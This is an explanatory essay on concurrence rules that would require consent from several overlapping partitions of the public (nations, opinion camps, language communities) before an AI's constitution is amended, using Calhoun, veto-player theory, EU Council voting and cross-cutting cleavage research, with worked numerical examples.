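# Requiring consent from several overlapping kinds of group before changing an AI's rules

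## What does it mean to ask several kinds of group for consent at once?

An AI's shared principles are a written text, usually called a constitution or a model specification, in which the company that builds the AI model sets out how it should behave. The company then trains the model to follow that text. Because the same text governs the answers people get in many countries and political and religious camps, a change that pleases most people can still go against the convictions of a whole group. Requiring each group's consent is one way to prevent that.

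These texts do change. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) call *Claude's Constitution* the final authority on what the company Anthropic wants from its model Claude, overriding any guidance that conflicts with it. They also expect parts of it to look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong in retrospect". OpenAI published the first version of its counterpart, the Model Spec, in 2024. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI reorganized the text on October 29, 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation.

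At OpenAI, anyone on the staff can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a broad set of people from different departments approves the final wording (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). OpenAI also draws on public feedback, and *Collective alignment* (2025), its account of a survey of over 1,000 people, says that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behavior for everyone. But no outside group can refuse a change. Anthropic aims for value judgments that "wide swaths of relevant stakeholders" can feel reasonably comfortable with, which leaves open who checks whether they do. The commentary *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* says that Anthropic does not address who has to approve changes, and that it is far too early to make the document difficult to amend. Any consent requirement makes amendment harder, because it gives somebody the power to hold up a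 correction.

### Groups, thresholds and vetoes

A partition divides a population so that each person falls into exactly one group. Age bands form a partition, and so do nations if everybody belongs to exactly one. But some people hold two passports or grew up with two languages, and whoever draws up the partition has to decide where to put them.

Ordinary majority voting counts all ballots together, regardless of partition, and a proposal passes with more than half. Under a concurrence rule, ballots are counted separately for each group of a partition. A group consents if the share of its members voting yes reaches a set threshold, and the proposal passes only if every group consents. In a group of 500 people where everyone votes, a threshold of more than half means that consent takes 251 people and refusal takes 250. At two-thirds, consent takes 334 and refusal takes 167. At unanimity,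 consent takes all 500 and refusal takes one.

A veto point is a group whose refusal is enough to stop a proposal. Under a concurrence rule, every group in the partition is a veto point, whatever its size. A blocking coalition is a set of people who can stop a proposal by opposing it together. For example, 250 objectors in a nation of 500 are a blocking coalition, and the nation is the veto point through which they act.

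A multi-partition rule applies a concurrence rule to two or more partitions of the same people at once. If the partitions are nations and opinion camps, each person casts one ballot, which counts toward both her nation's tally and her camp's. The proposal passes only if every nation and every camp consents.

### Calhoun's concurrent majority

The classic argument for such a rule comes from John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina and vice president of the United States, in *A Disquisition on Government*, which he finished just before his death in 1850 and which is reprinted in *Union and Liberty* (1992). Calhoun contrasted the numerical majority, which counts the whole community as a single unit, with the concurrent majority, which consults each interest "through its own majority" and requires the consent of each. He was defending slavery, which he told the Senate in 1837 was "a positive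 good", though he protested at once that people were taking the words out of context. The editors of an excerpt from Calhoun's *A Discourse on the Constitution and Government of the United States* observe that his theory in practice gave the southern states a veto over any attempt to regulate slavery, let alone end it. The people enslaved in those states had no say in how the states used that veto.

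Calhoun counted consent by state, and a state could consent while many of the people who lived there were completely excluded. That history shows how much depends on who divides people into groups, though it does not refute the general idea.

His theory also had a narrower gap, in how it treated disagreement within an interest. He granted that members might differ among themselves, but held that they would all have the same stake in what the government did, so each could trust the majority of his own interest against every other. *Notes on John C. Calhoun, A Disquisition on Government*, a set of university notes, finds it ironic that Calhoun showed that a single national interest was a fiction, yet assumed that each interest was uniform and that each citizen clearly belonged to one of them. If both assumptions held, one way of dividing people into groups would be enough, because everyone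 would have exactly one group that mattered, and that group would speak for all its members.

Calhoun also wanted the consent of each interest "either to put or to keep the government in action", so an interest could halt what was already under way. But a rule that requires each group's consent to amend an AI's principles covers only new changes. The existing text stays in force without anyone having to renew their consent, so a group that the first version served badly can block further changes but cannot undo what is already there.

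### Why one partition may not be enough

A rule that requires consent only from nations can override a group that is a minority in each of them. For example, two nations might each have 500 people, 200 of whom speak the same minority language. A company proposes to change its AI's principles in a way that makes the model less useful in that language. All 400 speakers object, and the other 300 people in each nation approve. Both nations then consent on behalf of all their members, with 60 percent support each. The company can make the change without the separate consent of the language community, which is two-fifths of everyone concerned.

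If all 400 speakers instead lived in one nation, that nation would refuse by 400 votes to 100, and the speakers would not need their own veto because the nation's veto would already protect them. Whether a second way of dividing people adds any protection therefore depends on how its groups overlap with those of the first.

Two partitions are cross-cutting if the members of each group in one are spread across the groups in the other. The textbook case is a society with two ethnic groups that have the same proportions of rich and poor. Partitions are aligned (political scientists say "reinforcing") if they divide people in nearly the same way, so that a person's group in one predicts their group in the other, as when one ethnic group is rich and the other poor. Most real pairs fall somewhere in between.

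A rule based on nations is less suited to protecting opinion camps than language communities, because speakers of a language tend to live in the same areas. People who want an AI to volunteer moral advice and people who want it to keep such views to itself may live side by side in every country, and the smaller camp could lose the vote in all of them.

Calhoun addressed the worry that some interests would not be asked for consent. He wrote that even a rule that consulted only "a few great and prominent interests" would largely prevent oppression. So much of the community would have to agree that too few people would be left to plunder, and too many would share the plunder, for oppression to be worthwhile. This argument is reasonable for taxes and public offices, which were much on his mind, but weaker for an AI's principles. A majority that wants a model to discuss religion in its preferred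 way, for example, does not need to gain any plunder from the people it overrules, so their small number does not protect them.

The opposite worry is that there is no natural place to stop dividing people into groups. Any minority that loses a vote can call itself a group, and if each person were a group of one, the concurrence rule would require unanimity.

### Two societies of 1,000 people

We can compare the choices using an example of 1,000 people, split evenly between two nations, A and B, and also evenly between two opinion camps, X and Y. An intersection is the set of people who share one group from each partition, such as the members of nation A in camp X. The example has two versions, which differ only in how each camp's members are divided between the nations.

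| Intersection | Crossing society | Aligned society |
|---|---|---|
| Nation A, camp X | 250 | 500 |
| Nation A, camp Y | 250 | 0 |
| Nation B, camp X | 250 | 0 |
| Nation B, camp Y | 250 | 500 |

In the crossing society, you can't predict a person's camp from her nation. In the aligned society, nation A and camp X have the same members, and so do nation B and camp Y.

Suppose everyone votes yes or no, and a group consents if more than half of its members vote yes. A company could seek consent from each nation, from each nation and each camp, or from each intersection of a nation and a camp. These are three different rules in the crossing society, and two imaginary proposals are enough to show how they differ. In both nations, camp X supports proposal P and camp Y does not. Everyone supports proposal Q except the members of camp X in nation A.

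| Group in the crossing society | Members | Yes to P | Yes to Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation A | 500 | 275 | 300 |
| Nation B | 500 | 275 | 400 |
| Camp X | 500 | 450 | 300 |
| Camp Y | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| Nation A, camp X | 250 | 225 | 100 |
| Nation A, camp Y | 250 | 50 | 200 |
| Nation B, camp X | 250 | 225 | 200 |
| Nation B, camp Y | 250 | 50 | 200 |

If the company asks only the nations, both proposals pass. P gets 55 percent support in each nation, although four-fifths of camp Y oppose it. If the company asks the nations and the camps, camp Y blocks P, but Q still passes with at least 60 percent support in all four groups. If it asks each intersection of a nation and a camp, Q fails too, because only 100 of the 250 people who belong to both nation A and camp X support it.

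Requiring consent from each intersection is stricter than requiring it from each nation and each camp at the same threshold, even though both rules use the same two partitions and create four veto points. If more than half of each intersection says yes, more than half of each nation and each camp must have said yes too, because nations and camps are made up of intersections. Proposal Q shows that the reverse does not hold. The number of groups also grows much faster under the intersection rule as partitions are added. With ten partitions of two groups each, a multi-partition rule requires consent from 20 groups, while there are 1,024 possible intersections, more than the number of people in the example.

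In the aligned society, the nations, the camps and the occupied intersections are the same two sets of 500 people, so the three rules give the same result on every proposal. If nine-tenths of camp X and one-fifth of camp Y support P, as before, nation A casts 450 yes votes and nation B casts 100. Nation B refuses, so there is no need to ask the camps. Proposal Q has no counterpart, since everyone in nation A belongs to the same camp.

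### More vetoes or fewer?

People can have opposite expectations about such rules. One is that dividing people into groups in more ways creates more vetoes. If two camps must consent as well as two nations, four groups can refuse a proposal instead of two, and extra conditions cannot make it easier to pass. Someone who reasons this way will expect an AI's principles to stay in an early wording once enough kinds of group have a say.

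The other expectation is that mixed membership makes vetoes rarer. In the crossing society, every member of nation A shares a camp with half of nation B. Nation A can refuse what nation B accepts only if people with the same broad opinions vote differently in the two nations, which will not happen often if opinion guides their votes. Drafters who look for support in both camps will also find it in both nations.

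The two expectations could both be right. The argument about added vetoes concerns what the rule does with a given set of votes, whereas the argument about mixed membership concerns how people come to vote as they do. A society could have twice as many groups entitled to refuse a change and still see fewer refusals, if mixed membership changed how people voted.

Vetoes may also change behavior by themselves. Calhoun thought that interests able to block one another would be driven to compromise even on the most divisive questions. The United States is poor evidence either way. By March 1850, in the last major speech he wrote, Calhoun had given up on compromise over slavery. In the *Discourse*, he argued that only a return to the concurrent majority could resolve the crisis.

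## Does a second way of dividing people add vetoes?

Suppose a company already needs every nation's consent to change its AI's principles, and critics want it to require every opinion camp's consent as well. The new vetoes matter only if they can stop a change that every nation would have approved, and in one kind of case they never can.

### Groups made up of smaller groups

Suppose each nation consists of provinces, and a group consents when more than half of its members vote yes. If every province consents, every nation does too. A nation's support is the average of its provinces' support, weighted by population, and an average of figures above 50 percent is also above 50 percent.

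The argument works for any threshold, and for any two partitions in which each group of the coarser one is a union of groups of the finer one. Let a coarse group consist of k smaller groups with n₁, …, nₖ members, of whom y₁, …, yₖ vote yes, and let t be the share that a group has to exceed. If every small group consents, then yᵢ > t·nᵢ for each of them. Adding up these k inequalities gives

y₁ + … + yₖ > t · (n₁ + … + nₖ).

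The left side is the number of yes votes in the coarse group and the right side is the number they must exceed, so the coarse group consents.

A company that has the consent of every province therefore gains nothing by also asking the nations. Requiring a separate overall majority adds nothing either, because the whole population is also a union of provinces. The intersections of nations and camps were one example of this.

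The proof holds only if the threshold for nations is no higher than the threshold for provinces. If provinces consent at more than half but nations need two-thirds, a proposal with 60 percent support everywhere wins the consent of every province but no nation. Each ballot must also have the same weight in both tallies. Suppose a company uses a survey that too few young people answered, and gives their answers extra weight in the national figures but not in the provincial ones. A nation could then refuse even though all its provinces had consented.

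### From crossing to aligned

In the crossing society of 1,000 people, no camp is a union of nations, so the proof does not apply. Suppose 80 percent of camp X and 30 percent of camp Y in each nation support a milder version of proposal P. Each nation then has 200 yes votes from its 250 members of camp X and 75 from its 250 members of camp Y. As with P, both nations consent with 55 percent support, and camp Y blocks the proposal if it has a veto. In the aligned society, nation B has the same members as camp Y, so with 30 percent support it refuses even if camp Y has no veto.

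The next table covers the cases between these two. The camps' support stays at 80 and 30 percent, but members of camp X move from nation B to nation A, and an equal number of camp Y's members move from A to B.

| Camp X members in nation A | Camp X members in nation B | Support in nation A | Support in nation B | Does camp Y's veto change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 250 | 55% | 55% | Yes |
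| 280 | 220 | 58% | 52% | Yes |
| 300 | 200 | 60% | 50% | No |
| 400 | 100 | 70% | 40% | No |
| 500 | 0 | 80% | 30% | No |

For this proposal, camp Y's veto stops mattering once camp X's share of nation B falls from half to two-fifths, because nation B then splits 250 to 250 and refuses by itself.

A camp's veto can matter more on other proposals. Suppose everyone in camp X is in favor, but only 50 of them live in nation B, alongside 450 members of camp Y. Nation B then consents if more than 200 of those 450 vote yes, or about 44 percent. Camp Y refuses at 50 percent or less. If its members vote alike in both nations, its veto matters only when its support is between about 44 and 50 percent. In the crossing society, where nation B has 250 members of camp X, the veto matters whenever camp Y's support is above zero and no more than 50 percent. So a second partition adds real vetoes if it cuts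 across the first, adds a veto only when a group is closely split if the two nearly align, and adds none if they fully align.

New vetoes can also make old ones redundant. In the crossing society, if the members of each camp vote alike in both nations, each nation's support is the average of the two camps' support, so whenever both camps consent, both nations do too. If a company started with two national vetoes and added two for the camps, the national vetoes would then block nothing that the camp vetoes didn't already block. The national vetoes matter again when people in the same camp vote differently depending on their nation, as they did on proposal Q, which everyone supported except camp X in nation A. How often real groups split that way is an empirical question.

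### Counting the vetoes

Suppose a company divides the public into 10 nations, 5 language communities, 8 demographic strata (such as four age bands, each split by sex) and 4 opinion camps. A multi-partition rule creates 10 + 5 + 8 + 4 = 27 vetoes. If every intersection of these groups must consent, there are up to 10 × 5 × 8 × 4 = 1,600 vetoes.

Both figures are upper limits. If each nation has only one language, each language community is made up of whole nations, so the five language vetoes can never block a change that the nations let through. That leaves 22 vetoes that might matter. Only 320 of the 1,600 intersections would have any members, because a nation with one language has nobody in the other four communities.

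Asking every intersection for consent also creates a statistical problem. Suppose all 1,600 are occupied, the company polls ten random people in each, and 70 percent of the people in every intersection support a change. About 15 percent of the samples will have fewer than six yes votes, and so no majority, which means the company should expect around 240 refusals by chance. The smallest of the 27 larger groups would be nations, with 1,600 respondents each, and a sample that large would almost never show support as low as half when the true figure is 70 percent.

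*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on building AI models that reflect many people's values, warns more generally that each added way of dividing people leaves fewer observations in each subgroup. It suggests that researchers can make estimates for sparse groups more stable by drawing on data from other groups, as long as they state their assumptions. This is sensible for describing opinion but harder to defend for a veto, because the company would be recording a group's consent based partly on what other people said.

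Some real institutions also have redundant conditions. The Treaty of Nice, signed in 2001, set voting rules for the European Union's Council of Ministers, where each member state's government has a seat. A proposal needed enough weighted votes and the support of a majority of member states. If any member asked for a check, the supporting states also had to represent at least 62 percent of the EU's population. Felsenthal and Machover (2001), in *The Treaty of Nice and Qualified Majority Voting*, calculated the effect of each condition. In one of the treaty's two versions for an enlarged union of 27 states, any set of states with the required 258 weighted votes was already a majority of members, so the majority condition had no effect. The population condition changed the outcome in 3 of the 134,217,728 ways 27 states can split between yes and no. In the version for 15 states, it changed the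 outcome in 15 of 32,768.

The Council does not require consent from each group in a partition, so this is only an analogy. But the cause is the same as in the aligned society. Large states had both the weighted votes and the people, so a coalition that passed one test nearly always passed the other. In Lisbon in 2007, the EU agreed on a replacement system that dropped the weighted votes and kept two tests, one for states and one for population. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) cites an analysis by Moberg that found that even this "double majority" was not really double, because the population test dominated.

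The number of clauses in a rule is therefore a poor guide to how much it restricts. Voting theorists use a stricter count called the dimension, which is the smallest number of weighted votes, each with its own weights and quota, that reproduces a rule exactly when a proposal must win all of them. The Nice version for 27 states in which the population test changed three outcomes has dimension one, because Felsenthal and Machover could rewrite its three clauses as a single weighted vote. The Lisbon rule also has three clauses, but Kurz and Napel (2015), in *Dimension of the Lisbon Voting Rules in the EU Council*, showed that its dimension is at least 7 and at most 13,368. Its dimension is so large because the third clause is an exception to the others, and it takes many "and" conditions to reproduce one "or". A multi-partition rule has no such exceptions. With 27 groups, its dimension is at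 most 27, and it is lower if some of the vetoes are redundant.

### How few people can block a change

The number of vetoes also differs from the number of people needed to use one. Under a concurrence rule that requires more than half of each group, the smallest blocking coalition is half of the smallest group.

If the company with four partitions consults 16,000 people, spread evenly, each nation has 1,600 people, and 800 of them can block a change. The language communities, strata and camps are all larger than the nations, so adding them raises the number of vetoes from 10 to 27 but leaves the smallest blocking coalition at 800. One more partition that contained a religious community of 60 people would cut the smallest blocking coalition to 30. If every intersection had to consent, five people could block a change.

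So a company that worries about deadlock should look at the size of the smallest group before it counts the groups. Dividing people a second way into large groups still matters, because it gives more sets of people the power to block. In the crossing society, suppose 250 members of camp Y, split equally between the two nations, oppose a proposal that everyone else supports. They can block it only if the camps have vetoes as well as the nations.

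The second partition does not change the minimum number of supporters a proposal needs, though. Under the nations-only rule, the crossing society needs 251 yes votes in each nation, 502 in all. If the camps must consent too, 502 votes can still be enough if 126 come from nation A's members of camp X, 126 from nation B's members of camp Y, and 125 from each of the other two intersections, because every nation and every camp then has 251. The proposal passes over the objections of 498 people, although 250 objectors from a single nation or camp would be enough to block it.

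Some rules tie a group's power to block more closely to its size. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), a paper on collective consent, measures a coalition's veto power by the share of options it can rule out whatever everyone else does. It describes a condition under which a fifth of the voters can exclude an option only if they all prefer more than four-fifths of the options to it. Nobody has to say in advance which groups count, whereas a concurrence rule gives large powers to small sets of people because of the group they belong to.

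The EU's Lisbon rule deals with the problem by setting a minimum number of objectors. A proposal needs the support of 55 percent of the member states, representing 65 percent of the population, but at least four states must vote no to block it. In 2014, when the union had 28 members, Germany, France and the United Kingdom together had almost 42 percent of its population, so without the minimum they could have blocked any proposal by themselves. With it, the other 25 members could pass a proposal even though they fell short of the population test, as Kurz and Napel point out.

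### A veto that the others absorb

So far the comparison has taken each group's votes as given. Political scientists usually start from what each decision-maker wants and work out which changes could pass. Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for a person or body whose agreement a change requires. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) proved that adding a veto player never enlarges the set of changes that can pass. It may leave the set unchanged, and Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, explained when that happens.

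Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how readily an AI model volunteers moral advice, where 0 means never. One group likes 3 best, another likes 7 best, and each prefers whatever is closer to its favorite point. If the current text puts the model at 1, the first group accepts any increase that stops short of 5, since 5 is as far from 3 as 1 is. The second group accepts any increase. A change can therefore pass if it ends between 1 and 5.

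Suppose a third group, which likes 5, also gets a veto. If the current text is at 1, this group accepts anything between 1 and 9. That includes every change the other two would agree on, so the same changes can pass as before. This is true wherever the current text is. If it is between 3 and 7, the first two groups want to move it in opposite directions, so no change can pass with or without the third. In Tsebelis's terms, the existing veto players absorb the new one. A third group that likes 2 would not be absorbed. With the text at 1, it would accept nothing beyond 3, and would block changes to 4 that both of the others want.

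The rule holds when a proposal covers several issues at once. If each position is a point on a map, anyone who prefers the proposal to the current text is closer to the proposal, and so is on the proposal's side of a line drawn midway between the two. If all the existing veto players are on that side, a newcomer whose position lies among theirs must be too, and will also prefer the proposal.

This explains why some vetoes can have no effect in the crossing society. Suppose the members of camp Y are spread evenly along the scale from 1 to 5, and those of camp X from 5 to 9. A group that decides by majority will follow its middle member, who is at 3 in camp Y and at 7 in camp X. Each nation contains half of each camp, so its middle member is at 5. If the camps already have vetoes, giving vetoes to the nations adds nothing, because both nations will accept any change that both camps accept.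 If only the nations have vetoes, a text at 6 can move to 5. Giving vetoes to the camps would block that move, because camp X prefers 6. When a company adds these two partitions, the second can therefore have a large effect or none, depending on the order.

The idea has two weaknesses as a guide for drafting rules. First, when a change covers several issues, a large group does not behave exactly like one person with a single favorite point, because different majorities within it may accept different changes. Tsebelis answers that each group still behaves much like its center, and that the error usually shrinks as the group grows. Second, positions can change, which is a more serious problem for a rule that will last. A French president from the same side as the parliamentary majority adds nothing as a veto player. But when François Mitterrand, a Socialist, faced a right-wing majority, he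 refused to sign the government's ordinances, and the majority had to pass the same measures as ordinary laws. Likewise, a camp whose veto adds nothing on moral advice may hold the most extreme position on privacy.

Tsebelis faced this difficulty when he rated how hard it is to amend democratic constitutions in *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* (2025). If the electorate's opinion lies between those of a country's two chambers, a referendum makes an amendment no harder to pass. But he could not know this in advance for every amendment, so his index counts the referendum in full. For a second chamber, he could measure how much its party makeup differs from that of the first. In Germany, both chambers must approve an amendment by two-thirds, and the distance between them is 0.281, so he multiplies two-thirds by 1.281 to get 0.854. Two chambers with the same makeup have a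 distance of zero and count as one. The drafters of a rule for an AI's principles could similarly estimate how far two partitions overlap today, but they couldn't know how each group will feel about amendments that nobody has proposed yet.

### When most groups are enough

Many constitutions do not give every group a veto. In a legislature with two houses, for example, each house divides the voters into constituencies, and a law needs the support of most constituencies in each division, through their representatives. Economists have studied this rule in more detail than the stricter rule that every group must consent. The classic treatment is *The Bicameral Legislature*, a chapter of Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962).

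The example begins with nine voters, three from each of three interests. In the table below, each column elects one member of the House and each row elects one senator.

| | Labor | Property | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate constituency 1 | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
| Senate constituency 2 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Voter 6 |
| Senate constituency 3 | Voter 7 | Voter 8 | Voter 9 |

A law needs two of the three members in each house. If the Labor and Property voters combine everywhere, they control two seats in the House and can elect every senator, so they can pass laws at Trade's expense. But if Labor and Trade voters combined to elect one of the two senators whose votes a law needs, the law must benefit all three interests to pass both houses. The same rule can work like simple majority voting or almost like a requirement of unanimity, depending on whether the same alliances form in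 both houses.

The two economists then tried a larger example, with 49 voters in a seven-by-seven square. Again the columns elect one house and the rows the other, and a law needs the support of four voters in each of four constituencies in each house. The smallest coalition that can pass a law has 16 voters, who fill a block of four columns by four rows. A single house elected by columns would also need 16, so the second house does not raise the minimum.

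Buchanan and Tullock argued that such a coalition would not hold together. They were thinking of laws that a minority wants badly enough to compensate other voters for their support. All 16 voters are needed in both houses, and if one of them demands a bigger share of the gains, the others can't replace him without replacing his whole row or column. In a 199 by 199 square, where the block contains 10,000 voters, dropping one member would mean dropping 99 others with him. Every member therefore has a reason to hold out for more, and the bargaining becomes too difficult.

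The organizers can instead replace a difficult member with two people, one who restores the majority in his row and one who restores it in his column. A voter who is necessary in both houses is then worth twice as much as a voter who is necessary in one. If the organizers pay at those rates, they save nothing by looking for people who count twice, so the supporters who win one house will overlap with those who win the other only by chance.

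From this assumption they could work out the likely size of the coalition. Winning one house takes about half of the voters in half of the constituencies, or one-quarter of all voters. Winning the other takes another quarter. If the overlap is random, a quarter of the first set also belongs to the second, which is one-sixteenth of everybody, and the sum has to leave them out once to avoid counting them twice:

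1/4 + 1/4 − 1/16 = 7/16.

In the 199-by-199 square, that is about 17,500 of the 39,601 voters, roughly 2,500 of whom are necessary in both houses. If the two houses have identical constituencies, the same supporters win both, so one-quarter of the voters is still enough.

Buchanan and Tullock's figure of 7/16 is probably too high even on their own assumptions. It is based on the organizers for each house recruiting supporters without looking at the other house's list. But a person recruited to win a row also votes in a column, so the coalition would have about five-eighths of the vote in each constituency it needs, when just over half would do. Organizers who took this into account could manage with about three-eighths of all voters, even without favoring those who are in both a needed row and a needed column. That is still half as many again as with identical constituencies, so the main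 point holds. Buchanan and Tullock also had no historical cases to check the figure against, because no legislature had two houses whose constituencies crossed completely.

In *Towards a theory of bicameralism*, Grofman, Brunell and Feld (2011) considered the chapter one of the most neglected parts of a famous book, and restated its results as the shares of voters needed to pass a law.

| | Both sides care equally | A minority cares more |
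|---|---|---|
| One house | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Two houses, identical constituencies | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Two houses, crossing constituencies | 1/2 | 7/16 |

The middle column shows that the difference nearly vanishes when both sides feel equally strongly. A minority then cannot offer members of the majority enough to change their votes. In a large population, the majority will usually also be a majority in most constituencies of both houses, however they are drawn, so both houses will pass what it wants.

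This makes crossing constituencies more selective than a higher threshold. A single house could also demand the support of 7/16 of the voters by requiring seven-eighths of its members to agree, since half the voters in seven-eighths of the constituencies is 7/16 of all voters. But that requirement would apply to every law, including those that an ordinary majority supports and nobody feels unusually strongly about. For an AI's principles, the closest thing to trading votes would be a package of amendments, each important to a different minority. A rule requiring the consent of most nations and most camps, where the two divisions cross, would make such packages harder to put together but would hardly affect a single amendment that mattered equally to everyone.

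Grofman and colleagues also extended the formula to houses that need more than a simple majority of their members. If a share q of the constituencies in each house must agree, the coalition is q − (q/2)² of the voters. For three-quarters of the constituencies, that is 39/64, or 61 percent. The coalition reaches half of all voters when q is about 0.59. When every constituency must agree (the concurrence rule), it is three-quarters of the voters.

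That last figure calls for even more caution than the original 7/16. With every constituency in play, each supporter counts in both houses, so just over half of the voters can supply a bare majority in every row and every column, like the 502 supporters in the crossing society. A company that moved from a nations-only rule to one with nations and camps would need its majority to fall in the right nations and camps, but it would not need to win over three-quarters of the public.

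The proof about groups made up of smaller groups also fails when only most groups, rather than all, must consent. Suppose that nine House districts form three states, and that each state elects a senator. A coalition could win five of the nine House seats with bare majorities in all three districts of one state and in one district of each of the others. But its supporters would be only about a sixth of the voters in the second and third states, so it would win one of the three Senate seats and its law would fail. The division into states therefore adds an obstacle, which it could not do if every district had to consent. An overall majority requirement is no longer redundant either, because a coalition with 7/16 of the voters would not meet it.

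Buchanan and Tullock thought that nested constituencies protected people less than crossing ones, and that constituencies that cross only in part favor some voters over others. In one of their examples, each senator shares four of his seven voters with a single member of the House. Those voters can win seats in both houses by organizing once, while the others have to build a separate alliance for each house. Buchanan and Tullock called the shared voters' arrangement "a sort of prefabricated bargain" and suggested that American farmers had long enjoyed something like it. Under a rule that required consent from most nations and most camps, people whose camp was concentrated in their own nation would have the same advantage over people whose camp was scattered.

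## Do mixed memberships make vetoes rarer?

Whether a group uses its veto depends on how its members vote. Political scientists have long argued that people oppose one another less fiercely when the divisions between them, called cleavages, cut across one another. They developed this argument to explain elections and civil wars, so only part of it applies to a rule about consent.

### Why crossing divisions might calm a conflict

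The idea goes back to the German sociologist Georg Simmel's *Soziologie* (1908). *Crosscutting Cleavages and Political Conflict* (Gordon, Landa and Le Bihan, 2015) distinguishes two mechanisms that later writers proposed, one sociological and one political.

The sociological mechanism concerns people whose groups pull them in different directions. The American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset wrote in 1960 that a man whose groups all favor the same political choice is "much less likely to be tolerant of other opinions". He thought that people who feel conflicting pulls have an interest in keeping the conflict mild. In the crossing society, suppose nation A and camp X are on one side of a dispute and nation B and camp Y are on the other. The 250 members of nation A in camp Y and the 250 members of nation B in camp X then belong to one group on each side, and together they make up half the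 population.

The political mechanism can work even if nobody becomes more tolerant. When divisions cut across each other, people who lose on one question can be on the winning side of the next, so they have a reason to keep accepting the results. Gordon and colleagues trace this argument to the political scientists David Truman and Robert Dahl, among others. Dahl expected conflict to stay moderate as long as no ethnic, religious or regional group faced indefinite exclusion from government.

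Political parties can also have a moderating effect. *Cross-Cutting Cleavages and Social Conflict* (Goodin, 1975) gives the example of a socialist party with both Protestant and Catholic supporters, which can't take an extreme position on religion without losing some of them. Anyone organizing a refusal under a concurrence rule would have a similar problem. To make nation A refuse, a campaign that appeals only to camp X would have to win over every member of that camp in the nation if the society is crossing, but only half of them if it is aligned.

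### When the pulls cancel out

A simple calculation shows how conflicting group influences could affect vetoes. Suppose 65 percent of the 1,000 people support a proposal. Membership in nation A and membership in camp X each add 10 percentage points to a person's chance of supporting it, while membership in nation B and membership in camp Y each subtract 10.

In the crossing society, nation B's support is then 45 percent among its members in camp Y and 65 percent among those in camp X. Nation B and camp Y each have 55 percent support overall, so both consent. In the aligned society, everyone in nation B is in camp Y. Both memberships lower their support, and the nation refuses with 45 percent in favor. Total support is the same in the two societies, and people in the crossing society are no more tolerant.

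The next table adds proposals that appeal to nation A and camp Y instead, and proposals on which each membership makes a difference of 15 points.

| Strength of each pull | Groups that like the proposal more | Lowest support in any nation or camp, crossing society | Lowest support in any nation or camp, aligned society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | Nation A and camp X | 55% | 45% |
| 10 points | Nation A and camp Y | 55% | 65% |
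| 15 points | Nation A and camp X | 50% | 35% |
| 15 points | Nation A and camp Y | 50% | 65% |

When each pull is 10 points, the crossing society consents to both proposals and the aligned society to only one. When each pull is 15 points, the crossing society refuses both, because a single pull leaves a group evenly split. The aligned society still consents to the proposal on which the pulls cancel out. So mixed membership makes vetoes rarer when each division has a small effect, but it can make them more common when either division is strong enough by itself to keep a group from consenting.

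This assumes that the pulls add up, but they don't always. For example, only camp X in nation A opposed Proposal Q, which does not fit the pattern.

### Who loses, and how often

The political scientist Nicholas Miller examined the claim that crossing divisions spread losses around, using an example that he published in 1983 and corrected in *Pluralism and Social Choice* (Miller 1984). The example compares two cases. In both, a population votes on two questions, and 60 percent of the people are in the majority on each. The cases differ only in how far the majorities overlap.

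| | Reinforcing divisions | Crosscutting divisions |
|---|---|---|
| In the majority on both questions | 55% | 35% |
| In the majority on one question | 10% | 50% |
| In the minority on both questions | 35% | 15% |

The share of people who lose on both questions falls by more than half. But the average person gets her way 60 percent of the time in either version. Miller (1992), in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*, showed that this is true in general: average satisfaction depends only on the size of the majorities, and crossing changes only how evenly people share it. He measured inequality by how far people's satisfaction lies from the average, and for two questions this comes to

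2 × (share in the majority on both) × (1 − average satisfaction).

With reinforcing divisions, that is 2 × 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.44. With crosscutting divisions, it is 2 × 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.28.

Voting on more questions spreads the losses further. If a population votes on five unrelated questions and each has a 60 percent majority, only about 1 percent of people lose on all five. Nearly a third still lose on three or more, though, so "no group loses on everything" is a fairly weak promise. Miller acknowledged that distributing satisfaction equally might not make a political system stable unless satisfaction was also reasonably high.

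Miller (1983) also argued in *Pluralism and Social Choice* that the patterns of opinion that are supposed to keep a democracy stable are essentially the ones that make its majority decisions unstable. People who lost on different questions can combine to reverse both results. In the crosscutting version of his example, 15 percent of voters lost on both questions and 50 percent lost on one. A majority for reversing both results needs more than 35 of that 50 percent, so over 70 percent of the people who lost once must care more about the question they lost than the one they won. With reinforcing divisions, the reversal is impossible because 55 percent of voters won both times. Miller thought the instability was useful because it gives losers a reason to keep taking part.

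A rule that requires every group's consent removes much of that reason, because any group that likes a change can refuse to reverse it. People who expect to be stuck with a result have more reason to vote against it. Crossing divisions could therefore make people more willing to accept losing an ordinary majority vote without making them more willing to give up a veto.

### How far do real divisions cross?

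Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor proposed the standard measure of crosscutting in *The Analysis of Political Cleavages* (1970). It is the share of all pairs of people who are in the same group under one division but in different groups under the other. For example, it counts two people from the same nation but opposite camps, and two people from the same camp but different nations.

The 1,000 people in the running example form 499,500 pairs. In the crossing society, each of the two nations has 250 × 250 = 62,500 pairs whose members belong to different camps, for a total of 125,000. Another 125,000 pairs share a camp but not a nation. The measure is 250,000 / 499,500, or about 1/2. In the aligned society it is 0, because everyone who shares a nation also shares a camp.

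Rae and Taylor's measure changes little with small departures from perfect crossing. In the earlier example, as members of camp X moved from nation B to nation A, camp Y's veto stopped changing the result once camp X was split 300 to 200. The measure is still 0.48 at that split, and 0.32 even at 400 to 100.

The number of groups also affects the measure. If the same 1,000 people belonged to ten nations and ten camps, with ten people in each combination of nation and camp, the two divisions would cross perfectly. But the measure would be only 0.18, because most pairs of people would share neither a nation nor a camp. Miller objected that the measure mixes up how the two divisions relate with how finely each one splits the population.

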